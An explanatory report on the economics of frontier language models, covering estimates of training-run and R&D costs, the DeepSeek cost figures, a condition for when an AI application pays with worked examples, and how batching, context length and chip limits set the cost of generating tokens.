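# The cost of training and running frontier AI models, and which low-value uses it allows

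## Fixed costs, running costs and what makes an application pay

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models, and they come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer pays once for the computation that produces the model. After that, answering each request costs money.

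Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but a short answer from a small model can cost well under a tenth of a cent. A business deciding whether to use AI for a task has to consider the price of each answer rather than the developer's total spending. It also has to consider the cost of connecting the model to its systems, checking the model's work and dealing with mistakes. For cheap or rare tasks, these additional costs can determine whether using AI is worthwhile.

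### Tokens, training and inference

A token is a piece of text, which can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. The ratio varies by language, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

How a model processes those tokens depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) puts the number of parameters in leading models above one trillion. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer runs the model on a vast amount of text and adjusts the parameters step by step to improve its predictions. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

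Using a common approximation, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes a model with n parameters to need 6nd arithmetic operations to train on d tokens and 2nt to generate t tokens for customers. Each training token therefore takes three times as much computation as a token sold. Inference has used as much computation as training once customers have used three times as many tokens as the developer trained on (t = 3d). This comparison counts only operations for training and inference. It leaves out staff and failed experiments, and the paper treats training data as free. *Inference economics of language models*, a 2025 paper on serving costs, describes cumulative inference costs that match the initial cost of training and in some cases exceed it.

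### Who pays for what

Training is a fixed cost to the developer because it does not depend on how much the model is used. Once paid, it is also a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover the money. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, puts the sunk cost of a trained model at $1 million to $400 million. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more token or task. For a token, it comes from chips, memory bandwidth and energy, and it falls as the provider processes more requests at once on the same machines, until they reach capacity.

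The fixed cost per token falls as volume rises. A fixed cost of $400 million comes to $4 per million tokens when spread over 100 trillion tokens, and 40 cents when spread over ten times as many. No developer sets prices by this division alone, and once the model is finished, any sale above marginal cost leaves the developer better off than no sale. Over time, though, the margin on inference has to repay the cost of training, or the money has to come from another source.

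The blogger Sean Goedecke contrasts this with firms that host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A host that charged a high margin would lose its customers to another host offering the same model. Goedecke gives a market price of about 87 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and thinks this is probably close to the actual cost of serving it.

Buyers of frontier models pay far more than that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text that comes back). *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter as much for its everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Not all of the gap to DeepSeek's model is profit margin, because the models also differ in size and ability.

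OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. It charges a much lower rate for cached input, which is text it has already processed and can reuse. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI charges for it as output, so a one-line reply can cost more than its length suggests.

Users can also pay by subscription instead of by the token. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI included both GPT-6.2 models in its paid plans on the day it began selling them by the token. The subscription fee is a fixed cost, so another task costs the subscriber nothing extra until the plan's included usage runs out. The cost per task is the fee divided by the number of tasks.

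### The condition for a use to pay

A use of AI pays for the buyer when the average gain per task is above zero:

p·v − c − h − (1−p)·L − F/N > 0

The terms are:

- v, the value of a correct result, compared with what the buyer would have had without the model;
- p, the success rate, or the share of tasks the model gets right;
- c, the inference cost per task;
- h, the cost of checking and handling each output, right or wrong;
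- L, the loss from a failure, on top of going without v;
- F, the cost of setting the system up;
- N, the number of tasks it will handle over its life.

The developer's training cost has no separate term. It reaches the buyer only through c, in whatever margin the developer adds to the cost of serving. If two models do a job equally well at the same price, the buyer has no reason to care that one cost a hundred times as much to train. But a buyer who trains or adapts a model for its own purposes pays for that training directly, so the expense belongs in F.

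Most researchers have used shorter versions of this calculation. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt, c, by the success rate, p. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each correct answer costs 2c, and AI is worth using if c/p is less than a human expert would charge. This calculation is right when the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free and a wrong one does no harm, but much work doesn't meet both conditions.

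*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can cost to check a model's work. OpenAI researchers assembled tasks from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks they analysed for cost, an expert's time was worth $361 per task on average. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, did the same work for about 76 cents per task, a 474th of that. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review the result, at a cost of $86, and graders preferred the model's version to the human one only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every result and redoes those that fall short, the saving shrinks from a factor of 474 to 1.18.

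With those figures, v in the condition is $361, the value of the expert's time that a good result saves. L is zero because after a failure the expert does the work they would have done anyway, and treating that work as a loss would count it twice. The gain is 0.39 × $361 − $0.76 − $86, or about $54 per task. The older GPT-4o cost less, at about 7 cents, but would have lost the buyer about $41 per task because it succeeded so rarely that the reviews were mostly wasted. Newer models succeed more often, which raises the gain, but the $86 review cost remains until someone finds a cheaper way to check or decides to stop checking.

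Setting L to zero is generous, because Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation omits catastrophic mistakes. In a separate exercise, expert graders classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. At that rate, catastrophic mistakes that cost $3,000 each on average would wipe out the whole $54.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same 220 tasks and counted only p·v − c. The best of the five, GLM 5.2, produced output worth $74.19 per task and cost $1.92 to run, for a net $72.27. An $86 review would more than cancel that gain, though the comparison is rough because the two averages weight the tasks differently. The value v also depends heavily on the alternative. When the researchers compared the model with experts who already used AI, rather than experts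 working alone, its net value fell by 70% because it replaced less human time and had to beat better work.

Zellinger and Thomson ask what a buyer would pay to avoid a single error. They suggest more than $100 for a hospital's medical notes and perhaps $1 for product search in an online shop. In this report's terms, that price is v + L, since an error both forfeits the result and does damage. A more expensive model is worth using if the rise in p, multiplied by v + L, exceeds the rise in c. At $100 an error, an extra three cents per task is justified if it raises the success rate by more than 0.03 percentage points. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that buyers automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available and not worry about inference costs. The arithmetic supports this for such work, but it favours the cheaper model when an error costs cents.

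### Small values and small numbers

A low-value domain is a field where the condition is hard to meet because v is small or because N is small.

When v, the value of a correct result, is small, the buyer's total spending on each task must be even smaller. Buyers usually cut human checking first, because at a wage of $20 an hour, one cent buys 1.8 seconds of a person's time. If each task loses money before set-up costs, running more tasks increases the loss.

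With a small N, a correct result may be worth a good deal, but there are too few of them to repay F. Martin Fleming, Wensu Li and Neil Thompson give the example of a bakery in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* (2024). Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients. A computer vision system that took over the checking would save some $14,000 a year, far less than such a system costs. An industrial bakery has the same task in much larger quantity, and somewhere between the two lies what Brookings terms the minimum viable scale, the point at which the system and the workers cost the same. In the condition above, it is the N at which the gain is exactly zero:

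N = F / (p·v − c − h − (1−p)·L)

The bakery example comes from computer vision, where adapting a system to one job was expensive. A general language model that needs only written instructions can have a much lower fixed cost, F, and the minimum use needed to cover that cost falls in proportion.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants a model to sort short customer messages, with these made-up figures. A correctly sorted message is worth 5 cents (v = $0.05), and the model sorts 95% of them correctly (p = 0.95). Inference costs 0.2 cents per message (c = $0.002). Checking costs 1 cent per message (h = $0.01), which is enough for an automatic check or for a person to look at a small sample. Correcting a missorted message costs 20 cents (L = $0.20). Setting up the system costs $20,000 (F), and it will handle a million messages (N).

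The table compares this base case with two variations, one with half the messages and one with a model that costs 3 cents per message and is no more accurate.

| Dollars per task | Base case | Half the tasks | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of results, p·v | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Inference, c | −0.0020 | −0.0020 | −0.0300 |
| Checking and handling, h | −0.0100 | −0.0100 | −0.0100 |
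| Failures, (1−p)·L | −0.0100 | −0.0100 | −0.0100 |
| Set-up, F/N | −0.0200 | −0.0400 | −0.0200 |
| Gain | 0.0055 | −0.0145 | −0.0225 |

In the base case the company makes a profit of $5,500 over the life of the system. Inference is the smallest of its costs, at $2,000 out of $42,000. A buyer who looked only at c/p would compare a cost of about 0.2 cents with a value of 5 cents and expect a return of more than twentyfold.

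If the number of messages halves, the company loses 1.45 cents on each one instead of making a gain. If inference were free, it would still lose 1.25 cents per message. The company needs about 784,000 messages to break even.

More messages would not make the more expensive model profitable, because each one loses a quarter of a cent before set-up costs. Greater accuracy would not help enough either. Even if the 3-cent model never made a mistake, the company would still lose a cent per message, because an error here costs only 25 cents (v + L) and only five percentage points of errors remain.

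At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, three cents covers 1,750 input tokens and 400 output tokens, or roughly 1,300 words in and 300 out. The same tokens would cost three quarters of a cent on GPT-6.2 Sol, and the company would then break even at 95% accuracy. They would cost less than a twentieth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI listed in September 2026 at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens.

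But a cheap model has to be good enough. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth a quarter of a cent per message, which is more than the inference bill in the base case. The gain disappears if the success rate drops below 92.8%.

A company that expects only 500,000 messages should not build the system, but if it learns of the low volume after spending the $20,000, it should keep the system running. The set-up cost is sunk by then, and each message still brings in 2.55 cents more than it costs to handle. Over 500,000 messages the company recovers $12,750 and loses $7,250 overall, whereas switching the system off at once would lose it the full $20,000.

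## What it costs to train a frontier model

Developers rarely publish what they pay to train a frontier model, so most public figures are estimates by outsiders. These usually cover only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Outsiders can estimate the cost of that run from the number of chips used, how long they ran and the price of the chips. Experiments, failed attempts and salaries are harder to trace, although together they cost much more than the final run.

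### Estimating the cost of a final run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cost of a training run by adding the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity.

1. Find the price of one installed chip. This starts with the purchase price of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Multiplying by about 1.64 covers the rest of the server, and multiplying by a further 1.23 covers the network that links the servers.
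2. Reduce that price to its value on the day training starts. A chip that works perfectly still loses value as better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assume a rate that leaves 72% of the value after one year.
3. Count the chip-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.
4. Charge for depreciation during the run. A year of use costs about 32% of the chip's starting value, so the hardware cost is 0.32 × starting value × chip-hours ÷ 8,760, the number of hours in a year.
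5. Add electricity. This is the chip-hours multiplied by the average power draw, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains on 10,000 chips that cost $25,000 each when they came on the market a year earlier. Servers and networking double the price to about $50,000 per chip, and a year's depreciation leaves about $36,500. Each chip-hour then uses up $1.34 of hardware value, so a 100-day run of 24 million chip-hours uses up $32 million. If each chip, with its share of the other equipment and cooling, draws 1.28 kilowatts, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $3 million. The run costs $35 million, but the cluster cost about $500 million to buy.

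The same gap appears with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Cottier and colleagues put its final training run at $40 million and the purchase of its hardware at $800 million. The smaller figure is the right measure of the model's cost, since the chips can be used for other work afterwards, but the larger one is closer to what somebody had to pay before training could begin.

The simpler cloud-rental method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly rental price, and it gave figures about twice as high on average. Both methods use the same chip-hours, so the whole difference comes from the hourly rate. Cottier and colleagues think public rental prices overstate what frontier developers pay, because these companies own their chips or negotiate private deals. But their own method leaves out the data centre building, its staff and the cost of acquiring data, so it probably underestimates the cost somewhat.

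Researchers often don't know the chip-hours either, so they estimate them from the model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide that number by the operations a chip performs in an hour. Chips never reach their rated speed in practice, and Denain and Wu assume they run at 15% to 35% of it in ordinary training. That range alone can change the estimate of chip-hours by a factor of more than two.

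### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. The original analysis, summarised in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covered 45 models, and a revised version covers 41. In both, the cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

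Google's chips are a weak point in this estimate. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess their price from manufacturing costs and from comparable GPUs. For one generation, the two approaches gave $2,203 and $12,119 per chip. Without the models that used Google's chips, the estimated growth in training costs rises to about threefold a year.

The current trends are steeper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these rates for frontier models:

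- Training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020.
- Training cost is growing 3.5 times a year.
- The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023.

The three rates are roughly consistent. If developers use 5 times as many operations each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as many, the cost should grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods and chip performance per dollar has not improved steadily. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

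Training costs have risen because developers use far more computation, and better chips have offset only a small part of the increase. Faster improvement in chips also raises the cost estimates, because existing chips lose value sooner. Replacing the older depreciation rate with one based on Epoch AI's current figure would add about a fifth to the hourly charge for a new chip.

A different measure shows slower growth. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database at each date. That cost rose roughly tenfold in the three and a third years from GPT-4 to July 2026, so it about doubled each year, compared with 3.5-fold annual growth. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing the most expensive recent ones.

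### Estimates for recent models

One of the most detailed recent estimates is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour gives that figure, and so does adding depreciation and electricity. These two methods used to differ by a factor of two, but they now agree because $2 is close to the hourly cost of owning the chip. Their agreement is weak evidence that the total is right, because both depend on the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

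Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, the true cost has roughly an 80% chance of being between $200 million and $750 million.

GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on large amounts of text.

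Cost estimates for the leading models of 2026 rest mostly on past trends. If the cost of the largest runs had grown 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion. But in July the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database was still in the hundreds of millions. Either the database is missing more expensive runs or growth has slowed, and the public evidence doesn't show which. A range of $500 million to $3 billion seems reasonable for the most expensive run of 2026.

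Smaller open-weight models cost at most a hundredth as much to train. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours used to train several of them. Where it gives no cost, the table below assumes $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost of the run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million | Epoch AI, both methods |
| GPT-4.5 | about 185 million | about $390 million | midpoints of ranges from Epoch AI |
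| Apertus-70B | about 6 million | about $12 million | hours from *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| gpt-oss 120B | 2.1 million | about $4.2 million | hours from *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | about 1.4 million | about $2.75 million | hours and cost from *Buy versus Build an LLM* |

The chips are not identical, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

### Why the final run is a minority of the cost

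Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Cottier and colleagues tried to include this work in their cost estimates for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed total computation was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and they estimated staff pay from lists of contributors. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, counting company shares as pay. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%.

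Hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost about $90 million, while hardware and electricity for the final training run cost $40 million. Including staff, development cost more than $100 million.

Later evidence suggests a higher multiple. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on press reports, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of an expense that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. The reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year were projections.

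Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The final runs' share of computing operations would be higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

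The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop its Olmo 3 models, of which the final runs took 1.49 million, according to its own measurements in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). At $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and the whole development $16.7 million. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the laboratory used to generate training data.

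Experiments took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, compared with about half for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since each needs its own experiments. Experiments took 68.5% of the time in the initial training on text and more than 91% in every later stage. Cottier and colleagues may have assumed a lower multiple because they based it on older models with simpler training.

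One of the later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Producing those attempts is inference. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, this inference used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to that model. Cheaper inference therefore makes this stage of training cheaper.

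Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of three developers in 2025.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

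Anthropic's column is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's own projections. At all three companies, R&D computing cost more than serving customers. The difference was smallest at Anthropic, which had by far the largest sales. At Z.ai, R&D computing cost about twenty times as much as serving customers.

### What DeepSeek's figures cover

One of the most quoted training costs is for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Initial training accounts for $5.328 million of that. According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips.

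The reported number of GPU-hours is plausible for what it covers. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported number.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025. In a later version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company gave a training cost of $294,000. This covers three items:

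- $202,000 for a preliminary model called R1-Zero
- $10,000 for creating training data
- $82,000 for R1 itself

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 figure for R1 doesn't include the cost of that base model, which it puts at about $6 million. The cost table also has no entry for the trial experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

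The compute reported for V3 also leaves out the training of the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. It includes only 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training, while training R1 and R1-Zero took 142,000.

CTV News reported R1's $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman's figure is more than 300 times as large, but it covers at least the base model, while R1's covers only the last stages of training.

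A fairer comparison is between the combined cost of V3 and R1, about $5.9 million, and the $40 million cost of GPT-4's final run, which is about seven times as much. It might be fourteen times as much if GPT-4's run were also priced at rental rates, which gave figures twice as high on average. DeepSeek also trained V3 well over a year after GPT-4 came out, using newer chips and published research.

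The comparison with OpenAI's $5 billion is even worse, because that sum paid for a year of research on many models. DeepSeek's equivalent figure is not public. If its final runs made up the same share of R&D computing costs as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the total R&D computing for V3 and R1 would have cost roughly $26 million to $61 million. DeepSeek would still look inexpensive, but by a much smaller margin than the headlines implied.

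### Whether followers need less experimentation

A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Denain and Wu list several ways, such as published papers, rumours and distillation (training on a leading model's outputs). Sometimes just knowing that a result is possible helps. A follower that skips the failed experiments will probably spend a larger share of its R&D computing on final runs.

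MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges. But Z.ai is a follower too, and its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points, each with a wide margin of error, are not strong evidence either way.

The MiniMax figure is also uncertain. It depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on those models. Denain and Wu also put MiniMax's R&D computing at $141 million over four quarters, while Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives $142 million for three of those quarters. If the second figure is right, the four-quarter total was higher and the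 share lower.

Even precise shares would not show how much followers save. A follower that needs a tenth of the experiments and trains a model a tenth of the size saves 90% on both, but the share of its spending that goes to each is the same as the leader's. OpenAI's R&D computing cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 35 times as much as MiniMax's.

A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar work within one laboratory would be better evidence, and the French laboratory Kyutai has made one possible by sharing its records. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) examines the development of Moshi, Kyutai's model for spoken conversation. Developing the ordinary language model within Moshi took about 6.5 times the computation of that model's final run. The main speech model, which had few precedents, took about 40 times the computation of its own final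 run.

This is a single project, but it supports the idea that developers using known methods need much less exploration. It also suggests that the savings are limited, since Kyutai's language model followed well-established methods and its development still took several times the computation of the final run. A developer using known methods that budgets only for the final run will probably run out of money.

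## What it costs to generate a token

Once a model is trained, the cost of a token is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in that hour. The hourly cost hardly depends on the workload, but the number of tokens varies enormously. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of one class of Nvidia machine, which produced 804 tokens per second when it served five requests at once and 48,929 when it served 1,536. If the machine costs the same per hour in both cases, a token costs about a sixtieth as much in the second. But with 1,536 requests, each user received 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and the first token could take nine seconds to appear instead of a fifth of a second.

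### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. For each token, the model computes and stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. This process is called attention, and the stored numbers are called the KV cache.

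In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The processor can hold only a tiny part of the parameters at once, so the chip has to read them from its main memory again for every new token.

Nvidia's H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it could do almost 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token for one user takes only two operations per parameter, and an 8-bit parameter is one byte. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory, therefore limits how fast it generates tokens, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

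When a model reads a 1,000-token prompt, the chip does 2,000 operations for each byte of parameters it loads, so arithmetic limits its speed. Ege Erdil, in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that chips use three to five times as much of their arithmetic capacity when reading short prompts as when writing. This is a good reason to charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input.

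### A worked example

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit form fills 70 gigabytes. It could run on one chip that reads 3.35 terabytes per second and rents for $2.50 an hour. The chip reads all the parameters once for each token, which takes 20.9 milliseconds, so a single user receives about 48 tokens per second. At that rate the chip generates 172,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $14.50 per million.

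If 64 users send requests at the same time, the chip can read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for all 64, which is called batching. The arithmetic takes 64 times as long as before, but that is only 4.5 milliseconds, and the chip can do it while it reads the parameters from memory. Each user still gets 48 tokens per second, and the cost drops to about 23 cents per million tokens.

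| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | $14.51 |
| 8 | 48 | $1.81 |
| 64 | 48 | $0.23 |
| 300 | 48 | $0.05 |
| 600 | 24 | $0.05 |

When a batch serves about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

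The example assumes that the chip always runs at its rated speed and spends no time processing prompts. It also leaves out the attention data, so the lower rows of the table are unrealistic.

### How long contexts limit the batch

Users can share the parameters, but each conversation has its own attention data. In an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, this data takes about 160 kilobytes per token. The parameters fill about 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 62,500 tokens of attention data. Each of 64 users would get less than 1,000 tokens, or about 730 words, for the prompt and answer combined.

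If the 64 users have 8,000 tokens each, their attention data comes to 82 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Two chips can barely hold both. They also have to read all the attention data for every new token, so the cost rises from 23 cents to 49 cents per million tokens.

At 100,000 tokens of context, each user's attention data fills 16 gigabytes. Reading it costs $3.32 per million output tokens, and a larger batch can't reduce this because each user's data must be read separately. Erdil does the same calculation for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, and gets $6.06 at $2 per chip-hour. With more than seven such users in a batch, the chips spend more time reading attention data than parameters.

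Model designers have found ways to shrink this data. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. But it needs several times as much arithmetic for attention, which can become the new limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts prompts, parameters and attention data together for a much larger model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and takes up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form. It runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. With b users in the batch, the rack needs:

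- 1.5b milliseconds of arithmetic, of which two thirds goes to reading prompts;
- 869 + 0.5b milliseconds of memory reading, where the 869 is almost entirely the parameters, read a thousand times, and the 0.5b is attention data.

Providers can overlap the two by processing some users' prompts while the memory is busy with other users' answers. The batch then takes as long as the longer of the two. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and adding more users beyond that saves nothing further. With 25,000-token prompts, they are equal at only 130 users.

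Epoch AI also estimates that if all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran only this model, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. So a prompt 16 times as long makes each output token about 40 times as expensive if the chips have to process every prompt from scratch.

### Why real costs are higher

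As in training, chips fall short of their rated speeds. Erdil assumes they reach at most 75% of rated memory bandwidth, which would raise the cost in the example from 23 cents to 30 cents. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model and found larger losses. The calculations fit the runs best when they assumed 65% of rated arithmetic speed, 30% of rated bandwidth and an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Accounting for these losses reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

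In the example, the same losses would raise the cost to about 81 cents and slow each user to 13 tokens per second. These figures are probably too pessimistic for one chip, because the 30% also reflects the time that chips in a rack spend exchanging data. But most frontier models don't fit on one chip, so their providers have to pay for that time.

Processing the prompt also costs money, about 0.04 cents for an 8,000-token prompt in the example at the full rated speed. For a 1,000-token answer, this adds 39 cents per million output tokens, unless the provider can process the prompt while generating other users' answers. The provider also has to pay for staff, failed requests and the hours when few people are using the service.

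### Erdil's model of speed and cost

Erdil asked how fast a provider can serve a model at a given cost per token. For one chip, with negligible attention data, the time to write one token for every user in the batch is:

time = max( wP / M , 2Pb / A )

Here P is the number of parameters, w the bytes per parameter, M the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and A the operations per second. The first term is the time to read the parameters and the second is the time for arithmetic. Dividing the result by b gives the chip time per token, and multiplying that by the rental price gives the cost. The two terms are equal when b = wA / (2M), which is the 300 users in the example.

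A provider that wants more speed can split the model across G chips, so that each reads only part of the parameters:

time = T + max( wP / GM , 2Pb / GA )

T is the time the chips spend waiting for each other. A language model consists of many layers that run in sequence, and in each layer the chips have to combine their results about four times. Erdil first approximates the wait as:

T = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√G − 1)

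Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the wait, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower. Llama 3 70B in 16-bit form runs fastest on 26 H100s, which generate at most 234 tokens per second for one user.

The formula also implies a rule of thumb that, for ordinary models, in which every token uses all the parameters, top speed falls with the square root of model size. A model four times as large therefore runs half as fast. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion and 56 for 405 billion. Erdil found both consistent with the speeds that leading providers offered.

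In this simple version, top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service. Erdil considers this unrealistic because it assumes the links between chips can carry unlimited data. Chips have to exchange more data when the batch is larger, so providers have to reduce the batch to go faster, which raises the cost per token. The full version includes this limit, along with attention data and more realistic delays.

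Erdil predicts which combination of speed and cost providers will choose by assuming that customers maximize speed^α ÷ price. An α of about 3 fits the market data best, which implies that customers would pay eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The table gives some of the resulting predictions for short contexts, at $2 per H100-hour. Erdil's text and table differ on whether these predictions use an α of 3 or 4.

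| Model | Chips | Users per batch | Cost per million tokens | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 7 | 136 | $0.27 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 54 | 247 | $1.10 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 8 | 58 | $1.31 | 61 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit, reported design) | 100 | 213 | $4.53 | 61 |

Erdil checked the cost model against 2024 prices for open-weight models, where competition should keep prices near cost. The hosting company Fireworks offered Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million. Under the simple version of the cost model, Fireworks was charging less than twice what the chips cost to rent.

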